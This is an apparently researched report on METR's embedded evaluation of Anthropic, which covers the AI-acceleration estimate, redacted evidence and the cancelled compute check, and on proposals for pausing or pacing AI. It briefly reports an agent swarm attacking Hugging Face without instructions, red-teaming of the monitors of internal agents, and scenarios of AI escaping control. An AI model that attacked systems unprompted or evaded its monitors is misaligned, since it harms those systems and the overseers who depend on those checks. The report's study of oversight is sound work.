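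The donors METR names include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose funder, Jaan Tallinn, is an observer on Anthropic's board. They do not include Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's money is therefore independent of Anthropic itself, but not of everyone with an interest in the company.

### The September commitment

In the September 2026 essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and cited the supervisors who work alongside staff inside some banks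 as a precedent.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access began by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

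A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Accenture may find the second condition harder to meet than METR does. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). If some of Anthropic's share goes to Accenture, Anthropic will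 be paying its own evaluator. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest published study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, so it began before Amodei made his commitment. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, computing power used for training, headcount and records of how staff used AI.

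METR saw some information that was unavailable to other outsiders, including scores for models Anthropic had not released and the dates when models became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

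METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. The assessment's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
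|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Assuming a different distribution of task difficulty can change the estimate by more than that uncertainty does, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

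METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but the people it interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence about the company's progress.

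The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can mark the answer right or wrong. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, included it and added that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The redacted evidence and the cancelled check

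The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October for embedded evaluators. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

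Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

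The reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a cheaper way to train models, publishing it would help its rivals, and anyone worried about the race should want it to stay secret. But the same reason could justify hiding nearly anything about how fast a company is moving. A single figure for algorithmic progress reveals much less than the method behind it, so a company could publish the figure and withhold the method. METR's next assessment will show whether the narrower October categories make a difference. They will change little if Anthropic counts measures of progress as information about its architectures.

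Anthropic also stopped one part of the study midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic named the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, gave its own figures, and promised that outside evaluators would monitor such measures.

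This is the clearest case so far of a developer preventing work on an unwelcome question. Anthropic says it has always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to studying and reducing the risks of AI, so it would be embarrassed if only a small share of its computing power went to safety. METR reached no conclusion, but Anthropic knew its own figures and could still have feared the answer. It may also have had an ordinary reason, such as too little staff time or difficulty deciding whether an experiment counts as safety work. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing why it dropped the check, or by letting METR finish it.

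### What the August report left out

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

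Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence could be literally true and still mislead, because a gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold at that level. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains it, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

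1. It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI's part in the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, could plausibly explain the increase.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the published assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

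In the same week as METR's reports, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind, but without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the private August report was less confident than the public one.

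### The case against METR's independence

AP called METR an independent monitoring group. SE Gyges had questioned that description in a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing social ties between METR and Anthropic, shared offices, METR's small staff and Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access.

METR has social ties to Anthropic. Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI before Christiano founded the centre that METR grew out of. During the 2026 assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may soften a finding without noticing, and a reviewer can more easily correct what that person wrote than spot a question they never asked.

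Embedding evaluators makes the objection about shared offices harder to answer, since METR's staff now work on Anthropic's premises with Anthropic's laptops. They need to be there to learn how the company operates, but daily social contact with its employees also makes it harder to accuse them of negligence.

METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who also work on other developers' models. That is enough people to examine one subject closely but not to watch a whole company. In October 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work, it also warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. An evaluator that relies on the developer's records and interviews with its staff can catch weak reasoning more easily than deliberate concealment.

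The objection that evaluators depend on companies for access has the most evidence behind it. Anthropic declined to allow the check on computing power, and METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The danger is greatest when METR decides not to publish a criticism, because outsiders can't see it.

METR's defenders can reply that it disclosed the job offer, the cancelled check and the redactions, which a captured evaluator would have preferred to leave out. It has also repeatedly published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic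 had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Those findings are better evidence of METR's independence than its headline estimate of doubled speed. The estimate supported Amodei, who had already written in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. It also appeared in the month Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. Although the estimate was awkward for the August risk report, it also helped Amodei's argument, so its publication reveals little about whether METR would resist pressure. The May review and the criticism of the August report had no such benefit for Anthropic.

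### Auditors and bank supervisors

Amodei's comparison with banking can be checked against that industry's rules. Financial auditors are the other obvious model. In the United States, federal banking law governs the examiners who supervise national banks, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and related rules govern auditors of listed companies.

| | Auditor of a listed company | Examiner at a national bank | METR at Anthropic |
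|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | The law requires an audit; the company's audit committee chooses the firm | The law gives the examiner entry | Anthropic's voluntary commitment |
| Access | If the company withholds essential evidence, the auditor can refuse to give an opinion | All the bank's affairs | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Payment | The audited company | Fees that the regulator charges banks | Donors, plus free model use from developers |
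| Shares in the company | Forbidden for the audit team | Forbidden | Ruled out by Anthropic's criteria |
| Job talks with the company | The person leaves the audit while talks last | The examiner steps aside | METR disclosed the talks and had a colleague review the work |
| What the public sees | A signed opinion that the company can't edit | Very little, since examination reports are confidential | Detailed assessments with Anthropic's redactions |
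| Power over the company | Can refuse to approve the accounts | Can order changes and seek fines | Can publish criticism |
| Removal | The company can change auditors but must disclose it, along with certain disagreements | The bank can't dismiss the examiner | Anthropic can end the access |
| Who checks the checker | A national oversight board inspects audit firms | The regulator's superiors, its inspector general and Congress | METR's own conflict-of-interest policy |

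METR is more financially independent than an auditor, which depends on fees from the company it judges, and its findings are more public than a bank examiner's, which the public almost never reads. Its main weakness is that it has no right to be at Anthropic. If a bank told an examiner midway through an inspection to stop looking at its loans, the examiner could carry on and the bank would be in legal trouble. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only report it.

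Auditing also shows that an outside check can work even when the evidence is secret. Shareholders never see most of the evidence behind an audit opinion, but they can rely on it because auditors follow published standards, inspectors review their files and investors can sometimes sue over a bad audit. METR's readers have no such protection. The simplest remedy would be to let a second evaluator or a government body read METR's unredacted report and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports its conclusions, without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's rivals.

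Legal powers and a large staff are not enough either. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them was based in the office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year. Six outside evaluators at Anthropic will have to choose even more carefully where to look, and they must make that choice themselves if they are to uncover anything the company would rather hide.

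### Questions inside and outside the evaluator's reach

An embedded evaluator is well placed to answer questions about what the company's records show, such as whether Anthropic ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring caught agents that broke the rules, and whether the private risk report matched the public one. Outside raters find these questions the hardest to answer.

Evaluators can study other questions only if the company gives them access. The February risk report relied heavily on internal evidence, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. By November, METR could comment on redactions in its own assessment, which was an improvement, but Anthropic could still block a question about computing power.

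METR could in principle help establish whether Anthropic speeds up its rivals. It has also worked inside OpenAI, where one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 testing the monitoring of internal agents. An evaluator with release records from both companies could check whether either cut its safety testing after the other launched a model. But both companies would have to agree, and each has a commercial reason to keep its records from anyone also studying its competitor.

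Under the commitment, the evaluators' job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and assess how Anthropic trains its models. This work assumes that the company will keep training models, so it doesn't address whether Anthropic should build its next one at all. Bank examiners similarly check how a bank behaves after another official has decided to grant its charter. Frontier AI has the beginnings of an examiner but no official who decides whether a company may build models.

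The published terms don't forbid METR from saying that Anthropic should stop, and others can use its findings to argue for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the November assessment as a sign that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, and wrote that society could stop the developers or they could choose to stop. Cotra, writing for herself, warned that simply extrapolating the trend would imply superintelligence within a year. Neither had seen the redacted evidence. The METR staff who had seen it can't use it in a public argument, and they could lose access to the next model if they called for their host to shut down its main project.

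EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on what governments could do for embedded evaluators. It would cover who should pay them, what they should see and how they can stay independent. A law could give evaluators the same right of entry that bank examiners have. It could also let them choose their own questions and require companies to publish their reasons for blocking any question.

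## Research on pausing or slowing AI development

METR's staff check how Anthropic trains its next model, while other people ask whether anyone should train such a model yet. A pause would halt the training of more capable models, and pacing would deliberately slow it. Either could cost developers revenue, and a long pause could destroy much of their market value.

If a pause lowered AI valuations, safety funders could lose money too, which would shrink the budget for safety grants. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and developers' employees do. One commenter on Chen's notes about a crash in AI valuations thought a smaller budget might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in such a world.

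Complaints that funders neglect work on an AI pause often mix research with advocacy. Researchers study how one government could tell that another had stopped training, what should start or end a pause, and what would happen when training resumed, while advocates try to persuade the public and politicians to impose a pause. A foundation may have reasons not to fund a protest group that don't apply to an engineer who designs chip inspections. Someone who opposes a pause can also want the research, since it may show that a pause would fail.

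### Starting and ending a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligent AI before they build it. Four of its staff drafted a treaty that would stop developers from trying to build superintelligent AI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

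Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

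The draft also bans a narrow range of research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. The coalition would check compliance with the ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they list other drawbacks of the treaty, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead and the risk that inspectors learn secrets.

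Some supporters of a halt would start it as soon as governments agreed, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once one exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Others would wait for a trigger, such as evidence that AI has greatly sped up AI research. They argue that the world may get only one chance at a pause and should not use it too early. Supporters of an early halt reply that a campaign takes years to build, so people who want a pause later must start campaigning now. A trigger also requires a measurement that everyone trusts, and Anthropic has already found that its own tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

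The proposal is less clear about when the halt would end than about how it would begin. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They don't quantify any of these conditions. They say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that the halt could last decades. The United States and China would initially make up the council governing the agreement, and a country that was behind could keep finding the evidence inadequate while it caught up in other ways.

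*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists many open questions, including which existing institution could oversee a halt and what inspectors should do after a first alarm. According to the paper, the US government is best placed to study how states should respond to violations, because most of the experts work there. Philanthropic money alone would not be enough to get this research done.

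### Checking that a company has slowed down

Anthropic stopped METR from checking how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would make such checks routine. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI. Their method has five steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip, for how long, and with which model and data.
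2. It converts the hours into a common unit. If a new chip does three times the work of an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 3,000 H100-hours.
3. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Customers' conversations count towards capabilities if the company later trains on them.
4. The company estimates how much computing power stood idle, for instance in spare machines and new racks.
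5. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on research that barely affects capabilities. To slow down, it could cut capabilities research to 19 percent and use most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

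A company could cheat by hiding chips or mislabelling jobs. Purchase and electricity records can reveal hidden chips. If they point to 100,000 chips and the log covers only 92,000, the auditor knows to ask about the other 8,000. Mislabelling is harder to catch, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean have no crisp definition of capabilities work, so they include any job that improves capabilities at all. This closes a loophole but discourages safety research that also makes models more useful. Whatever its inventors intended, early work on preference-based training would have counted as capabilities research under this rule.

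Checking another country is harder because inspectors must first find the chips. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, power consumption, informants and intelligence to locate them, then give inspectors continuous physical access. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for visits. An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that data-centre inspections could often replace them. Governments willing to admit inspectors would therefore not have to wait for the technology.

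### What happens when the pause ends

Opponents of a pause often raise the overhang objection, which is that factories would keep making chips during the halt and developers would use them all as soon as it ended. Capabilities would then jump, leaving less time to notice and fix problems than steady development would have allowed.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that can quantify this. In his scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly every intellectual task. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, and it uses half of that power for capabilities research. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for it.

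If the developer pauses for a year at the start, it will have four times as much computing power when it restarts, so its research will run at twice the original speed. By Gan's formulas, it finishes about 11 months after restarting, instead of the 18 months it would have needed without a pause. The pause delays the last milestone by only about five months, and the developer passes through the most dangerous stages faster than it would have otherwise.

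The reply is to keep limiting capabilities research after the pause. If the developer cuts that research from one half of its computing power to one eighth, it uses the same amount as it would have used a year earlier, because its total has quadrupled. The research then takes the full 18 months, and the developer reaches every milestone a year late. The three eighths freed by the cut can go to safety research.

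This answers the objection only if somebody enforces the limit after the pause, when every developer is impatient to catch up. It also covers only chips, so progress can still jump if researchers spend the year finding better algorithms, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research. Governments could also remove the overhang by decommissioning AI chips and the factories that supply them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to keep the chips so people could go on using existing AI.

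Gan also tests a more cautious policy, in which the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and later gives that research everything that capabilities work does not need. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its targets. But customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Few companies could survive two years without sales. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, customers lose about 4 percent under a milder version of the policy. The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so these results are useful mainly for comparing policies.

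Growing computing power also makes cheating easier during the pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, there is soon little left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. But as the follower's computing power grows, it could advance faster in secret. After both countries have honoured the pause for two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months.

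The less time the leader has to respond, the more closely it must monitor the follower. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile when the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8. Doubling the cost would require a response time of almost 14 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day, so the countries would never agree to pause.

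The AI Futures Project's main plan for an agreement between the United States and China includes a five-year pause. In Gan's example, even halving the cost of monitoring supports a pause only about half that long. The exact length depends on the payoffs assumed for each country, but the result is a reason to fund cheaper verification before anyone has decided whether to pause.

### Elmore's allegation

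Holly Elmore left a job at the research organisation Rethink Priorities to campaign for a pause and now directs PauseAI US. She has written that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She alleges that its staff lied to her and that the real reason was Anthropic's interests.

Elmore knows first-hand about the refusal, but not the motive behind it. Her post doesn't repeat the reasons she heard, so outsiders can't judge whether they were nonsensical. Coefficient does not appear to have published its reasons either. The closest available substitutes are public statements by two people who worked there.

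In his October 2023 post *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the views were his own and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He thought advanced AI would bring enormous risks, and had spent much of the previous few months helping to get companies to adopt safety frameworks, which let development continue under certain conditions. When someone asked elsewhere whether he worried about how much he could lose from a pause, he answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights.

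Karnofsky therefore had a financial reason to dislike a pause and was openly promoting a different policy. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* says he helped run the organisation until July 2023. Elmore gives only the year of her refusal, so he may or may not still have been in charge at the time.

The other statement is by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI grants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from years of work behind the scenes, not from "splashy public communications". Someone who believes this would rank a protest group low even if Anthropic did not exist.

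Other explanations also fit. A pause may have looked unachievable. Even in 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that governments lacked the political will for the treaty they proposed. A pause may also have looked premature. Amodei has since argued that pausing in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a grantmaker with no such interest could have reached it too.

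A funder may also have worried about its reputation. Elmore herself says that most people in effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety donors and researchers come from, reject a pause because they fear losing their standing with the companies and access to them. In that case, the funder would have refused because of access rather than Anthropic's share price. However, developers decide who gets that access, so a funder who protects it is still giving weight to their wishes.

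Finally, the proposal may have been weak. In 2023 Elmore was starting something new, and funders reject most new projects. She complained that people used demands for rigour as an excuse, writing that they stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause. A questioner later asked her what measurable gains her advocacy had produced. Her complaint is reasonable, because a campaign can hardly show results before it has money, but it applies to every new campaign that a foundation turns down.

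### The money pause groups did get

PauseAI US found other donors, which Elmore says include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She says her group is not particularly short of money for its age, and thinks it is probably healthier than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. Some private donors have also reached her conclusion without a foundation's help. One argued in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) that alignment research would quite likely come too late, so advocacy for regulation to slow or pause AI looked like the most promising use of money.

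The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported pause advocates even though its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an early investor in Anthropic and a board observer there. This is the strongest evidence against a general version of Elmore's charge, because it suggests that a stake in Anthropic isn't enough to make a funder refuse such advocates. The charge could still be true of Open Philanthropy, where other people made the decision and the personal ties to Anthropic were closer.

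Elmore projected a yearly budget of $440,000 for her three-person staff and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. The budget equals about 0.1 percent of the $400 million that Coefficient granted for AI safety in 2025. That percentage is less damning than it sounds, because it compares one advocacy group's budget with grants to a whole field of laboratories, think tanks and training programmes. It also leaves out everyone else who works on a pause, including MIRI's treaty team and the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter calling for one in 2023.

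A fairer comparison would add up what every funder gives to pause research and, separately, to pause advocacy, then compare each total with the funding for similarly difficult work that developers like. For advocacy, that work might be a campaign for more government spending on AI safety tests. If young groups with equally thin records got much more money for that campaign, Elmore's charge would be more plausible.

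Critics have also accused safety donors of the opposite bias. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists used philanthropies, nonprofits and political committees to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Elmore and Wang could both be partly right if donors readily fund proposals to slow AI but not proposals to stop it. Like Elmore's charge, Wang's doesn't establish bias, since people who sincerely fear AI would naturally fund one another's campaigns.

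### The employees' statement and Amodei's first essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

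The signatories wanted the option to slow down AI development and said that the world lacked the tools to do so, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In effect, more than a thousand people who build frontier AI were asking for the kind of research that Gan and Scher do. Some wanted more. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote in a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, now at the developer Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing tools for a slowdown before the government acted.

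The statement's claim that tools were missing was reasonable. Within about a week of it, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed domestic regulation for pacing, defined as controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a country or worldwide. Few groups were better prepared, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues worked at the AI Futures Project, which had just published a long plan for an international slowdown. Yet they had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and called none of them polished.

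In September, Amodei published the essay in which he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. He cited the recent acceleration of AI progress and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that a comparable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. One of his other two steps was for democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law restricts cooperation between companies. The other was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

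He wanted companies to keep training models rather than halt, but to take enough time to make them safe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead.

Other executives responded within hours. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing down. It had already delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards the week before Amodei's statement. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described the leaders' statements as new commitments, but Altman had said only that OpenAI was considering a slowdown.

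Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax. The White House later issued an accord, which Amodei described as recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that applies equally to every company tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader. This explains why the leader may welcome research on pacing but dislike research on stopping, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

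### Two weeks or twenty years

On November 30, Amodei published a sequel that outlines legislation. Under the outline, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day wait of its own. According to Parekh, it has also voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

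In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time the waits and the postponed training would gain. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's cap and MIRI's treaty.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who must act | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed training | The first stage of training one model | Anthropic | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Anthropic | 2–4 weeks |
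| 60–90 day wait | The same, at all frontier developers | US government | 2–5 months |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Capabilities research above 15% of computing power | Developers or government | About a year |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | United States, China and nearly all other countries | Possibly decades |

The first four estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. For the two waits, the lower figure is the delay before AI fully automates AI research, and the higher figure is the delay before it can do nearly all white-collar work. Postponing training gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues.

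Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the 14-day wait could gain at most 84 days if AI escaped human control after six more generations of models. He generously assumed that all progress would stop during each wait, but Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research, which helps explain why Lifland's figure is lower. Häggström calls the offer inadequate and thinks a developer that might destroy the world should stop even if its rivals do not.

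Amodei still rejects a halt because he fears authoritarian states and thinks careful companies can build powerful AI safely. In his second *Pacing the Frontier* essay, he writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

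The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States might use its lead over China to make AI safe without China's cooperation. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, far longer than that lead allows. He would pause AI research immediately, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Häggström's position doesn't depend on talks. Scher and colleagues would keep a global halt in place until the problem was solved.

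Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of Amodei's plan, to $98.85, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors apparently did not see the plan as a threat, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. They would presumably have reacted very differently if Amodei had announced an indefinite halt.

### Who is paying for the tools

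The July statement asked for government support, and it is hard to find a grant that any funder has publicly tied to it. The closest thing is *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures. It offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Its topics include helping the great powers coordinate, and it suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties in verifying agreements. Only part of the money is likely to go to those subjects. Applications closed on October 23, and some applicants may not hear until mid-December.

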